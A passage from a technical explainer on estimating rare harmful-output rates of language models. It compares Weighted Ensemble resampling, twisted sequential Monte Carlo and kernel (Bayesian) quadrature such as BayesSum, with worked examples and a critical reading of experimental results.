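3. **Resample.** It divides the available places among the occupied bins, equally in these experiments. It fills each bin's places by drawing from the texts in that bin, with probabilities proportional to their weights. The same text can fill several places or none.
4. **Reweight.** It shares each bin's total weight equally among the bin's places.

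After the final extension, the judge labels the finished completions. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful ones.

In a small example, four partial completions, A to D, each start with a weight of 1/4. After the first extension, A, B and C are refusing and D is complying, so the refusing bin has a weight of 3/4 and the complying bin has a weight of 1/4. Each bin gets two places. The draw for the refusing bin picks A and C. D fills both places in the complying bin, and the model continues the two copies independently. One copy, D₁, then turns into a refusal, while D₂ keeps complying.

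| | Refusing bin | Complying bin |
|---|---|---|
| After first extension | A, B, C: 1/4 each | D: 1/4 |
| After first resampling | A, C: 3/8 each | D₁, D₂: 1/8 each |
| After second extension | A, C: 3/8 each; D₁: 1/8 | D₂: 1/8 |
| After second resampling | A, C: 7/16 each | two copies of D₂: 1/16 each |

If one copy of D₂ ends up harmful and the other three texts are harmless, the estimate is 1/16. With four plain samples, the estimate could only be a multiple of 1/4.

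### Why the bins affect the variance but not the average

Let v be the probability that a partial completion ends up harmful if the model continues it. We don't know v, but we can use it to show why the estimate is unbiased. At the start, every completion is empty and has v = H, so the sum of each completion's weight times its v is H.

Extending the texts doesn't change the total on average, because the average of v over the possible next tokens is the current v. Resampling doesn't change it on average either. In a bin with total weight W and m places, a text of weight w gets m × w/W copies on average, each with weight W/m, so the combined weight of its copies averages w. In the toy case, A gets 2/3 of a copy on average, and each copy has weight 3/8, so the average weight is 1/4, the same as before resampling. At the end, v is 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones, so the total is the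 estimate. The average of the estimate is therefore H.

The choice of bins cancels out. Liu and colleagues prove that the program can even set the bins and the number of places during the run, provided that every occupied bin gets at least one place and the settings depend only on what has happened so far.

The variance does depend on the bins. It is the sum of two parts:

- for every extension, the average of Σ w²U over the texts, where U is the variance of a text's v after the extension;
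- for every resampling, the average of Σ (W²/m)V over the bins, where V is the weighted variance of v among the texts in a bin.

The first part comes from the model's own randomness and is small if the texts with the most uncertain endings have low weights. The second comes from the random draws within bins. If all the texts in a bin have the same v, it makes no difference which of them the program keeps, so V is zero. The ideal bin therefore contains texts with the same chance of ending in harm, whether or not that chance is known.

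Bad bins can make the estimate worse than plain sampling. If all four toy texts were in a single bin, the program would have a (3/4)⁴, or 32%, chance of losing D at the first resampling. Adding more bins doesn't necessarily help. If the program divides a bin into parts with 90% and 10% of its probability, and the division is unrelated to the ending, allocating samples equally between the two parts raises that checkpoint's contribution to the variance by 64%.

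### Learning which beginnings are promising

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo also resamples partial completions, but it changes the model's token probabilities too. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains "twist" functions to score how promising a partial completion is. The sampler raises the probability of tokens that lead to high-scoring texts, then weights the samples to correct for this. If the twist equalled v, the method would sample from the ideal proposal for importance sampling. But the twist has to be learned, and when harm is rare there are few harmful examples to train on.

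### Toxic stories

Liu and colleagues compared Weighted Ensemble with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and with the steered proposal of Angell and colleagues. The comparison used 20-token continuations generated by a larger TinyStories model, TinyStories-33M, and judged by a toxicity classifier. Each method had 14,336 samples per run. Weighted Ensemble used all of them for the estimate, while the other two used 10,240 for training and 4,096 for the estimate.

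The judge's score on an unfinished text can be a poor guide to its ending. In one run, a story about a "stubborn donkey" scored −1.19 after four tokens and −4.13 after eight, then finished at 9.29, above the threshold of 7. The hybrid version of Weighted Ensemble therefore bins by the model's internal activations at first and by the judge's score later. (The finished text has the donkey putting its head out of a hole and kicking something, which few people would call toxic. The experiment measures how often the classifier gives a high score.)

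For a prompt about a girl who finds a huge cabinet, the reference rate was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The table gives results over 40 random seeds, except for the plain sampling row, which is calculated.

| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs returning zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% |
| Steered proposal | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% |
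| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% |
| Weighted Ensemble, judge's score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, hybrid | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% |
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% |

The mean for the hybrid bins is within 4.2% of the reference, but a single run is far less accurate, since the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Even the mean of 40 such runs has a standard error of about 25%, and the reference has one of 28%. Agreement to within 4.2% is therefore partly luck, and the comparison can't show that the hybrid bins are more accurate than twisted sequential Monte Carlo, whose mean was off by 10.5%. (The shares of zero runs for Weighted Ensemble are all multiples of 1/34, so those rows may come from 34 runs instead of 40.)

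The standard deviation for plain sampling is √(1.24 × 10⁻⁵/14,336), or 2.94 × 10⁻⁵. The variance ratio (2.94/2.00)² is 2.16, which matches the gain that Liu and colleagues report for the hybrid bins. At this gain, reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 3.7 million samples instead of 8 million.

Both trained proposals gave estimates that varied more between runs than plain sampling would have with the same total budget, on this prompt and on the three other story prompts. Much of the difference arises because training used part of that budget. With only 4,096 samples, plain sampling would have a standard deviation of 5.50 × 10⁻⁵. The proposals improved on that for this prompt, but not by enough to make up for the budget used in training, though they might with a larger budget.

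But the proposals returned zero in only 11% to 13% of runs, compared with 84% for plain sampling. When a plain run of this size finds such a text, its estimate is at least 7.0 × 10⁻⁵, more than five times the reference rate. The proposals and the hybrid bins are therefore much better at showing that a prompt can produce such a text, even though a single run gives a poor estimate of the rate.

The hybrid result also depends on which activations the program uses and when it switches to the judge's score. Liu and colleagues tried 32 combinations of these choices on the cabinet prompt. All of them are unbiased, but 21 of the means were below the reference, and one was 5.7 times the reference. This pattern is expected if most runs underestimate the rate and a few greatly overestimate it. On the four story prompts, the combination in the table had gains of about 2.5, 2.2, 1.0 and 0.6, the last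 calculated from the reported spread. The gains were largest on the two prompts with the lowest harm rates.

A small spread between runs can be misleading too. On another prompt, Weighted Ensemble with only the judge's score had a reported gain of 23.6, but its mean was 88% below the reference. The runs gave similar estimates because they had missed most of the probability.

Within a single run, the copies make the estimate look more precise than it is. For the hybrid bins, the judge labelled 77% of the final texts toxic, and the reported effective sample size was 752. With that many independent hits, the relative error would be about 4%, but the spread between runs was 155% of the mean. The formula for effective sample size corrects for unequal weights but ignores the fact that copied texts share the same beginning. A tester should therefore repeat the whole procedure several times and compare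 the results.

### Harmful requests to larger models

The second experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with one harmful request per model in each of six categories. Each method had five runs of 1,024 samples. The reference rates came from 10,000 plain samples. The table gives three of the results for Llama, in percent, with standard deviations across runs.

| Category | Reference | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Steered proposal | Weighted Ensemble, hybrid | Standard deviation of plain sampling (calculated) |
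|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59 | 1.18 ± 0.54 | 1.79 ± 0.63 | 2.23 ± 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79 | 0.79 ± 0.42 | 2.13 ± 0.72 | 3.19 ± 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25 | 0 | 0.57 ± 0.13 | 0.31 ± 0.07 | 0.16 |

The hybrid version had the smallest error of the tested methods in all twelve cases, with errors between 6.5% and 34.9%. It was also faster, taking 90 minutes on Llama compared with 109 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 176 for the steered proposal.

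But the experiment has no results for plain sampling with the same budget, and plain sampling works fairly well at these rates. For disinformation and hate, the calculated standard deviation of plain sampling is slightly lower than that of Weighted Ensemble. In eight of the twelve cases, the mean of the five Weighted Ensemble runs differed from the reference by more than one standard error of the mean of five plain-sampling runs. The results therefore don't show an advantage over plain sampling, except perhaps for the rarer behaviours.

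The trained methods had a difficult task because their 768 training samples would include only about two harmful completions from the original model at a harm rate of 0.25%. That left 256 samples for the estimate. Angell and colleagues instead reused their settings across prompts, which reduces the training needed for each one.

### The same blind spot as importance sampling

Weighted Ensemble doesn't need the model's token probabilities, so with bins based on the judge's score, it can work through any interface that continues a partial reply. It also limits the weight of any one text. If N samples are divided equally among 12 bins, the limit is 12/N, similar to the cap from a defensive mixture with a one-twelfth share of plain completions.

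Reallocation can still miss a route to harm that looks harmless at first. Route B in the earlier example, where the model refuses and then complies, has a probability of 10⁻⁴. If its completions look like ordinary refusals until after the last resampling, they share a bin with nearly all of the model's probability. With 1,000 samples and 12 bins, that bin gets about 83 of them, so the chance of seeing such a completion is about 0.8%, compared with 9.5% for plain sampling. Most runs would then give an estimate that is too low, with nothing in the sample to indicate it. The 3/n upper bound doesn't apply to a run without harmful completions, because the samples are not independent.

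### When the definition of harm widens

After a test, a developer may decide that some replies counted as harmless should count as harmful. With Weighted Ensemble, the tester can run the new judge on the stored completions and add up the weights of those it marks as harmful. The new estimate is unbiased because the method gives unbiased estimates for any fixed set of harmful texts, even if the bins were chosen for a different set.

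A proposal trained on the old definition may rarely produce the newly harmful texts. The ideal proposal for the old definition never produces them, so no reweighting can recover their probability. For a less perfect proposal, let ρ be the share of the new harm rate that comes from newly included texts, and η the probability that the proposal produces one of them. Liu and colleagues show that the squared relative error from n samples is at least

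(ρ²/η − 1)/n

If ρ is 0.85, η is 10⁻⁴ and n is 4,096, the relative error is at least 133%. About two thirds of runs would contain none of the newly included texts, and the estimates from those runs would typically be about 15% of the true rate.

Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 for the rhinoceros prompt, without generating any new text. The reference rate rose from 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴, so newly included texts accounted for 85% of the new rate. The mean estimate was 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ from the hybrid bins, 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ from twisted sequential Monte Carlo, and 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ from the steered proposal. The last two were less than half the new reference rate, although all three methods had been within 8% of the old reference rate under the old threshold.

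Lowering a threshold favours Weighted Ensemble because texts that score between 3 and 5 probably resemble those the program was already copying. If a developer added an unrelated kind of harm, the beginnings of texts containing it might have gone into the bins with the most ordinary texts, where the program drops the most samples. An estimate from the reused samples would still be unbiased, but it could be less accurate than one from plain sampling.

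## How does kernel quadrature estimate an average?

In all the methods so far, the weight on a label depends on how the tester found the completion. Kernel quadrature instead sets the weights by how similar the judged completions are to one another and to the model's other outputs, on the assumption that similar completions have similar labels. The tester can therefore pick completions in any way, at random or by hand.

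### Kernels and the function norm

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that gives the assumed similarity of two outputs. It must be symmetric, and the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs must never be negative, whatever outputs xᵢ and numbers aᵢ we choose. Covariances between random variables satisfy the same conditions, so we can also read the similarities as covariances.

Suppose a model gives only two-word replies. The first word is "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", the second is "today", "tonight" or "tomorrow", and all nine replies are equally likely. Identical replies have a similarity of 1, replies that differ in one word have a similarity of 1/2, and replies that differ in both have a similarity of 1/4. This is an exponential Hamming kernel, e^(−λd), where d is the number of positions in which two texts differ and λ is ln 2.

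The function norm measures how much a function's values differ between inputs that the kernel scores as similar. To calculate it, we write the function as a sum of kernels, f(x) = a₁k(x, z₁) + a₂k(x, z₂) + …, and take the square root of the sum of aᵢaⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs. If the judge labels the three replies that begin with "Yes" harmful, the norm is 1.5. If the harmful replies are instead "Yes today", "No tonight" and "Maybe tomorrow", the norm is about 2.9. The harm rate is 1/3 in both cases, but the norm is larger in the second because every reply that differs from a harmful one by a single word is harmless.

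### The weights for three judged replies

Suppose the tester has judged "Yes today", "Yes tonight" and "No tomorrow". To find their weights, we first need the kernel mean embedding of each reply, which is its average similarity to a random output of the model:

μ(x) = Σ p(y | c) k(x, y), summed over all outputs y

Of the nine possible outputs, one is identical to "Yes today", four differ from it in one word and four differ in both. The embedding of "Yes today" is therefore (1 + 4 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4)/9 = 4/9, and the same calculation gives 4/9 for every other output.

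We also need the matrix K of similarities among the judged replies:

| | Yes today | Yes tonight | No tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes today | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Yes tonight | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| No tomorrow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The weights w solve one equation for each judged reply:

w₁k(xᵢ, x₁) + w₂k(xᵢ, x₂) + w₃k(xᵢ, x₃) = μ(xᵢ)

In matrix form, this is w = K⁻¹μ. The equations make the weighted set of judged replies resemble each judged reply as much as the model's outputs do on average. The two "Yes" replies have the same weight u by symmetry, and if v is the weight of "No tomorrow", the equations become

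u + u/2 + v/4 = 4/9
u/4 + u/4 + v = 4/9

The solution is u = 8/33, or 0.242, and v = 32/99, or 0.323. Each "Yes" reply gets less weight than the "No" reply because the two "Yes" replies provide partly the same information.

If the judge labels both "Yes" replies harmful and "No tomorrow" harmless, the kernel estimate of the harm rate is 0.242 + 0.242 = 0.485, and the plain average of the labels is 0.667. The true rate is 0.333 if harm depends only on the first word, so the kernel estimate is closer. If instead no two harmful replies share a word, "Yes today" is the only harmful reply of the three. The kernel estimate is then 0.242, and the plain average is 0.333, which by chance equals the true rate.

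The weights add up to 0.81 instead of 1 because the method assumes a value of zero where it has no information. An equivalent calculation shows this more clearly. We use the kernel to predict the label of every unjudged reply, then average all nine values. When the judge has labelled both "Yes" replies harmful, the values are as follows.

| | today | tonight | tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 (judged) | 1 (judged) | 0.55 |
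| No | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 (judged) |
| Maybe | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

Their average is 0.485, the same as the weighted sum. The prediction for "Maybe tomorrow" is low because that reply resembles a harmless one and has little in common with either harmful one.

### A worst-case bound and a posterior variance

The same weights have two justifications, which Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026), in *Bayesian Quadrature*, set out side by side. The first is a worst-case argument. For any weights v, let e be the largest error the weighted sum can make on a function whose norm is at most 1. Its square is

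e² = k̄ − 2 Σ vᵢμ(xᵢ) + Σ vᵢvⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where k̄ is the average similarity of two random outputs. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives the equations solved above, so no other weights on the same replies have a smaller worst-case error. The minimum of e² is k̄ − Σ wᵢμ(xᵢ). In the example this is 4/9 − 0.81 × 4/9, or about 0.085, which makes e about 0.292.

For a function of any other norm, the error is at most the norm times e. If harm depends on the first word, the bound is 1.5 × 0.292 = 0.44, and the actual error was 0.15. For the labelling with no shared words, the bound is 0.84 and the actual error was 0.09.

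The bound is certain, but a tester needs an upper limit on the norm to use it, and the labels provide only a lower limit. This lower limit is the norm of the predicted function in the table, which has the smallest norm of any function that fits the observed labels. If all the labels are zero, the lower limit is zero. The function that attains the worst-case error is zero at every judged reply, so it would produce the same labels as a function that is zero everywhere.

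The second justification uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution, and the kernel gives their covariances. In Bayesian quadrature, the tester uses this distribution as a prior for the unknown function and conditions on the observed values. With a prior mean of zero, the predictions in the table are the posterior means of the labels, and 0.485 is the posterior mean of the harm rate. The posterior variance of the harm rate is 0.085, which equals the squared worst-case error.

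The posterior variance depends only on the kernel, the model's distribution and the choice of replies, so the posterior standard deviation is 0.292 whether the judge finds three harmful replies or none. The labels can affect it only if the tester uses them to fit the kernel's settings. For example, the tester can multiply the kernel by a fitted constant σ², which leaves the weights unchanged but multiplies the variance by σ². With two harmful labels out of three, the maximum-likelihood value of σ² is 0.485, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.20. With three harmless labels, the fitted σ² and the posterior variance are both zero, the same failure as with the plug-in variance in plain sampling.

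The posterior variance describes how uncertain the tester is about the average, whereas the standard error of a Monte Carlo estimate describes how much the estimate would vary if the tester drew new samples. Judging the same three replies again would give the same answer every time. *Bayes-Hermite quadrature* (O'Hagan, 1991) explains that the function is random "simply because it is numerically unknown". A 95% interval from Bayesian quadrature would contain the true average for 95% of functions drawn from the prior, but this coverage isn't guaranteed for the particular function that the judge computes.

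The bound and the prior also describe different kinds of functions. Mahsereci and Karvonen warn that, under fairly mild conditions, a function drawn from a Gaussian process has a finite norm with probability zero. With a finite number N of outputs, every function has a finite norm, but the squared norm of a function drawn from the prior averages N. For nine replies the norm is typically about 3, so the worst-case bound is about three times the posterior standard deviation. For 14 million outputs the bound would be nearly 4,000 times as large as the standard deviation. A critic on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, under the heading *Probabilistic Integration* (2015), objected that the worst-case theory was already complete and that the probabilistic reading added nothing to it.

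### The case against Monte Carlo, and the replies

The idea of treating an unknown function as random goes back to Henri Poincaré in 1896. Persi Diaconis revived it in a 1988 paper. He wrote down an explicit formula for a function and asked what it means to "know" a function when having its formula doesn't tell us its integral. He also showed that some familiar integration rules are Bayesian quadrature under particular priors. With the kernel min(x, y), the posterior mean of the integral is the estimate given by the trapezoidal rule.

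O'Hagan had criticised Monte Carlo sampling a year earlier, in a paper called *Monte Carlo Is Fundamentally Unsound*. *Bayesian Monte Carlo* (Rasmussen and Ghahramani, 2002) summarises its two objections. One is that an importance sampling estimate depends on the proposal as well as on the data. Suppose two testers judge the same 100 completions and find one harmful, with a probability of 10⁻⁶ under the model. If its probability was 10⁻³ under one tester's proposal and 10⁻⁴ under the other's, their estimates are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The estimates differ by a factor of ten even though both testers have the same information about the judge.

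The other objection is that Monte Carlo doesn't use the locations of the points. If three random points include the same point twice, the plain average counts its value twice, although the repeat adds no information about the function. Points that are close together cause a milder version of the same problem.

In a 1991 paper, O'Hagan tested Bayesian quadrature on 500 randomly generated one-dimensional probability densities. Every version had a lower typical error than Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a standard non-random method, with the same number of points. With five points, the best version had a root mean squared error of 0.0086, compared with 0.0338 for Gauss–Hermite. Rasmussen and Ghahramani compared Bayesian quadrature with random sampling on a smooth one-dimensional function. With more than about ten points, the error of Bayesian quadrature fell much faster than that of random sampling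 and was well below that of the best possible importance sampler.

That last result does not apply to harm rates, because the ideal proposal for estimating a harm rate has zero variance and no method can improve on that. The function in the example takes both positive and negative values, so even the ideal proposal leaves some variance.

Rasmussen and Ghahramani also report two failures. With very few points, the fitted kernel sometimes implied a much smoother function than the true one, which gave a poor estimate with a very small stated variance. This problem disappeared at around 16 points. In another test, the method occasionally estimated a positive quantity as negative, because a Gaussian process prior allows negative values. They add that Gaussian processes cannot be applied directly to functions with discrete values, such as labels of 0 and 1. The worst-case bound still applies to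 such labels, since it requires only a finite norm.

The equations for w allow negative weights, which are the only way to get a negative estimate when no function value is negative. *Positively Weighted Kernel Quadrature via Subsampling* (Hayakawa, Oberhauser and Lyons, 2022) points out that with negative weights the error can be arbitrarily large when the function lies outside the kernel's space. The paper's method keeps the weights positive and summing to 1, so the estimate lies between the smallest and largest observed values.

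Defenders of Monte Carlo can answer that the points' locations are useful only to someone who knows something about the function. Pinochet Lobos (2019), in *On the optimality of the Monte-Carlo estimator*, considers plain averages over random points that each follow the target distribution but may depend on one another. If no single point has positive probability, independent points have the smallest worst-case mean squared error. Spreading the points more evenly can't reduce this error without an assumption about the function. On a finite set with equal probabilities, however, drawing without repeats is best, which supports O'Hagan's complaint about duplicates. Avoiding repeats lowers the variance by a quarter for three draws from the nine replies, but it would make no noticeable difference for a few thousand draws from 10⁵⁰⁰ equally probable texts.

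*Probabilistic Integration* (Briol, Oates and colleagues, 2015) resumed the debate by examining whether Bayesian quadrature has a role in statistical computation. Advocates say that it can track numerical error through a long computation and show which steps contribute most to that error. *Statistical Science* published the paper with comments from other statisticians. *Rejoinder for "Probabilistic Integration"* (Briol, Oates and colleagues, 2018) replied to them and discussed whether Bayesian ideas belong in numerical analysis at all.

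In *Unreasonable effectiveness of Monte Carlo*, a comment on the paper by Briol and colleagues, Owen (2019) answers O'Hagan's argument about irrelevant information. A Bayesian holds the points fixed because the tester knows them, but by the same reasoning the function is fixed too, which leaves nothing random in the error. The Bayesian therefore has to treat the function as random, and a Monte Carlo user has to do the same with the output of a random number generator, though arguably neither is random. Programmers have tested these generators intensively for decades, while Owen finds far less testing of whether Gaussian process intervals contain the truth as often as they should. Briol and colleagues' calibration plots stopped at 80%, apart from the trivial 100%, but cautious users want 95% or 99%.

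Owen also doubts that the prior represents what anyone thinks, because statisticians choose a Gaussian process largely for its familiarity and ease of computation. The resulting interval is therefore "not anybody's belief". A third objection is that solving n equations for the weights takes time proportional to n³. In Owen's illustration, a method that doesn't solve these equations could evaluate the function 2,048 times in the time a Gaussian process method took to handle 127 points.

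But Owen concedes that Monte Carlo is weaker for rare events, where the usual normal approximation fails and a good proposal distribution may not exist. The extra computation kernel quadrature needs also matters less when each evaluation of the function is itself very slow or compute-intensive. As a compromise, Owen suggests the two-step method that achieves Bakhvalov's randomised rate, with a Gaussian process as the smooth approximation and random sampling to correct it. If the tester draws new samples for the correction, a poor fit makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

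### BayesSum: quadrature for discrete outputs

Most of this work concerns integrals over continuous variables, but the average over a model's completions is a sum over discrete ones. Rasmussen and Ghahramani noted that the method could handle discrete inputs with a suitable kernel, but that the sums might be hard to evaluate. *BayesSum* (Kang, Briol and colleagues, 2025) develops a version for discrete inputs and appeared in conference proceedings in September 2026.

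The estimator is the one in the nine-reply example, w = K⁻¹μ. Kang and colleagues prove an error bound for it. Let S be the total probability of the judged outputs, and let C² be an upper limit on the kernel. If the outputs are all different, then

|estimate − true average| ≤ C × (function norm) × (1 − S)

The proof compares the weights w with a simpler choice, which weights each judged output by its own probability. With that choice, the error is the sum of p(x | c) × f(x) over the unjudged outputs. Each value of f is at most C times the norm of f, so this error is at most C times the norm times the total probability of the unjudged outputs. The weights w have the smallest possible worst-case error, so they satisfy the same bound.

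For the nine replies with harm decided by the first word, the bound is 1.5 × 6/9 = 1, much looser than the 0.44 given by the worst-case error. It also doesn't improve on the enumeration bound for harm rates, because C times the norm is at least 1 whenever any completion is harmful. The theorem shows that the estimate converges as the total probability of the judged outputs approaches 1, but not that similarity between outputs speeds up the convergence.

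Kang and colleagues also state that the error falls in proportion to N^(1 − α) for a function of smoothness α, which would be faster than Monte Carlo if α is above 3/2. In their derivation, however, α describes how quickly the outputs' probabilities fall, with the i-th most probable output having a probability proportional to i^(−α). The faster rate comes from judging the most probable outputs first, and would be the same for a function that is not smooth, as long as its norm is finite.

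The outputs must be distinct because a repeated output gives K two identical rows, and the equations then have no unique solution. Very similar outputs also cause numerical problems. O'Hagan could not get reliable figures for the smoothest kernels, under which all the points look almost the same.

The method also needs the kernel mean embedding, which is itself an average over the model's distribution. Kang and colleagues list exact formulas for several simple cases. For strings of d symbols, each drawn uniformly from m + 1 possibilities, the exponential Hamming kernel has the embedding

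μ = ((1 + m e^(−λ))/(m + 1))ᵈ

With m = 2, d = 2 and λ = ln 2, this gives the 4/9 from the example. If the embedding has no formula, the tester can estimate it from N random outputs, but Hayakawa and colleagues explain that this adds a term of order 1/N to the squared worst-case error. The worst-case error then stays at around 1/√N or above, no matter how many outputs the judge labels.

### The Stein kernel and active selection

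A Stein kernel avoids the problem because its embedding is exactly zero for every output. To construct one for strings of symbols, arrange the possible symbols in a cycle. For a single position, let x⁺ be the next symbol after x and x⁻ the previous one. From any function g, we can make a new function

g(x⁻) − [p(x⁺)/p(x)] × g(x)

Its average under p is the sum of p(x)g(x⁻) minus the sum of p(x⁺)g(x). Both sums run once around the cycle and contain the same terms, so the average is zero. We build the discrete Stein kernel by applying this operation to both arguments of an ordinary kernel, one position at a time, and adding up the results. This requires only ratios of probabilities, so we can do it even when we know p only up to a constant factor.

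With a prior mean of zero, a zero embedding would make every estimate zero. Kang and colleagues therefore treat the prior mean as unknown, with all values equally plausible beforehand. The weights then always add up to one. They are given by K⁻¹1/(1ᵀK⁻¹1), where 1 is a column of ones.

The tester can use any set of distinct outputs, so they can choose informative ones. Active BayesSum picks the output that would most reduce the posterior variance of the average, which is the one whose value has the largest squared correlation with the average under the current posterior. In the nine-reply example, the next choice would be "Maybe today" or "Maybe tonight". Either would cut the variance by 53%, compared with about 4% for "Yes tomorrow". Checking every output takes too much computation when there are many, so Kang and colleagues search a small random subset at each step.

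Like the variance, active selection's choice of which replies to judge next doesn't depend on whether earlier replies were labeled harmful, unless the tester refits the kernel. Splitting instead focuses on the texts that look most likely to become harmful.

### How BayesSum performed

Kang and colleagues tested the method on sums they could also calculate exactly or very accurately. One used a Poisson distribution with a mean of 30. Two others used strings of 15 symbols, with three options for each symbol, which gives 3¹⁵ (about 14 million) strings. In the uniform case, all strings were equally probable. The other case used the Potts model, a physics model also used in biology to study proteins, in which neighbouring symbols influence each other. For this case, they used the Stein kernel and samples from a Markov chain.

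For each method, they fitted a rate α such that the error falls in proportion to n^(−α).

| Method | Poisson | Uniform strings | Potts strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.455 | 0.530 | 0.540 |
| Stratified sampling | 0.454 | 0.552 | not tested |
| Importance sampling | 0.515 | 0.545 | not tested |
| BayesSum | 7.322 | 1.139 | 1.800 |
| Active BayesSum | 7.706 | 1.251 | not tested |

At these rates, ten times as many samples would divide the Monte Carlo error by about 3.4 in the uniform case and the BayesSum error by about 14. In the Potts case, the factors would be about 3.5 for Monte Carlo and 63 for BayesSum. Nearly all of the Poisson distribution's probability lies on the whole numbers from 10 to 55, so a few dozen distinct points cover almost the entire sum, which makes the Poisson rate less remarkable.

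The functions in these tests suit the method. In the Potts case, the function depends only on the average of the 15 symbols, lies between 0.5 and 0.88, and changes by at most about 0.03 when one symbol changes. In the uniform case, the fitted value of λ was 0.01, so even two strings with no symbol in common had a similarity of 0.86. Performance was about the same with λ at 0.03 and 0.1 but worse at 0.3 and 1. None of the tests used a label that is 1 on a tiny fraction of outputs and 0 elsewhere.

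In the uniform case, the advantage over Monte Carlo also shrank as the strings got longer. Kang and colleagues expected this, since Gaussian process methods are known to do worse in high dimensions. Even their longest strings were tiny compared with a 100-token completion from a vocabulary of 100,000.

Kang and colleagues checked calibration by repeating each experiment and counting how often the posterior interval contained the true value. The intervals were about right for the uniform strings and for a problem that mixed discrete and continuous variables. They were too wide for the Poisson and Potts cases, which Kang and colleagues attribute to unbounded kernels. Intervals that are too wide are safer than the overconfident ones Rasmussen and Ghahramani saw in small samples, but this check covers only a few smooth functions.

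Solving for the weights takes time proportional to n³, but the weights don't depend on the function, so a tester can compute them once and reuse them. Kang and colleagues reused weights when fitting a model of sales counts, which required a new sum at each of 800 steps. BayesSum with 10 points gave a better fit than Monte Carlo with 30 and took about as long (4.2 seconds, compared with 4.0). A tester who changed the definition of harm could also apply the old weights to the new labels with almost no extra computation, provided the same kernel still suited them.

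## Does kernel quadrature work on language-model outputs?

BayesSum did well on short strings with simple distributions and on functions that changed little when one symbol changed. Harm rates involve long texts, a distribution that comes out of a neural network, and a label that can jump from 0 to 1. To use the same weights, w = K⁻¹μ, a tester needs the kernel mean embedding μ(x), the average similarity between a completion x and everything the model could write. Kang and colleagues call the need for an exact formula a key limitation of their method. Their formulas are for simple distributions, and nobody has one for a language model paired with a kernel on whole texts. (A kernel that compares only the first token is an exception, because one forward pass gives the probabilities of all first tokens.)

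### Estimating the embedding from a pool

Without a formula for μ(x), the tester can draw a pool of N completions, leave them unjudged, and use the average similarity between x and the completions in the pool instead. The kernel estimate is then the average predicted label over the pool rather than over all possible outputs.

If the tester judges every completion in the pool, the predictions equal the labels, so their average is the plain Monte Carlo estimate no matter which kernel is used. The method can therefore help only when the tester judges fewer completions than the model generates.

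The size of the pool also limits how accurate the estimate can be. Even if the kernel predicts every label correctly, the estimate is only the harmful share of the pool, which has a relative error of about 1/√(NH). A relative error of 10% at a harm rate of 10⁻⁶ requires a pool of a hundred million completions, even though a good kernel reduces how many of them need to be judged.

Mahsereci and Karvonen doubt that there is a satisfactory way to avoid computing embeddings. They accept approximating the embeddings by Monte Carlo in some cases where function evaluations are few and resource-intensive, provided the approximation uses almost no resources by comparison. A harm test fits that description if generating text takes little compute and a human expert judges the outputs.

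### A kernel that counts differing tokens

To test a simple kernel on long texts, suppose every completion has 100 tokens, each drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000. The embedding of the exponential Hamming kernel, e^(−λd) for two texts that differ in d positions, can then be computed exactly, so any problems come from the kernel and not from the pool.

Two random completions have the same token at a given position with probability 1/100,000. In 99.9% of pairs they differ at all 100 positions, so nearly every pair has the same similarity, r = e^(−100λ). By symmetry, all n judged completions get practically the same weight, and the kernel estimate is the plain average of the labels multiplied by

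nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a decay of λ = 1, r is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If the judge labels all of 1,000 completions harmful, the posterior mean of the harm rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁴¹, with a standard deviation of 2 × 10⁻²². The estimate barely moves from the prior mean of zero because the kernel treats the judged texts as unrelated to all others. Plain sampling would give a 95% lower bound of 99.7% from the same labels.

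Making the weights add up to one prevents this failure. Mahsereci and Karvonen recommend it as a precaution when similarity may fall off too quickly in high dimensions. If similarity does fall off that quickly, each weight is about 1/n, so the result is roughly the plain average.

With a decay of 1/100, r is 0.37, and the estimate from a thousand judged completions is 0.998 times their plain average. For a function with a norm of 1, the worst-case error is about √(0.63/n), or 0.025 for a thousand completions, and it shrinks at the same rate as the error of random sampling. At either setting, the kernel adds no useful information about which texts resemble each other.

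With 100 positions and 100,000 possible tokens, a function that adds up a separate contribution from each token at each position has ten million unknown contributions. A thousand completions contain at most 1% of these token-position pairs. Real text is far less varied than uniformly random tokens, but it is still hard to compare position by position. An extra word at the start of a reply shifts every later token, so two nearly identical replies can appear to have almost nothing in common.

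### How large is the norm of a harm label?

The error bound is proportional to the function norm, which can be very large for a harm label. Suppose exactly one of the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts is harmful. Under the Hamming kernel, the squared norm of the label is a product of 100 factors, one per position, each about 1/(1 − e^(−λ)). With λ = 1, the squared norm is about 1.58¹⁰⁰, so the norm is about 9 × 10⁹.

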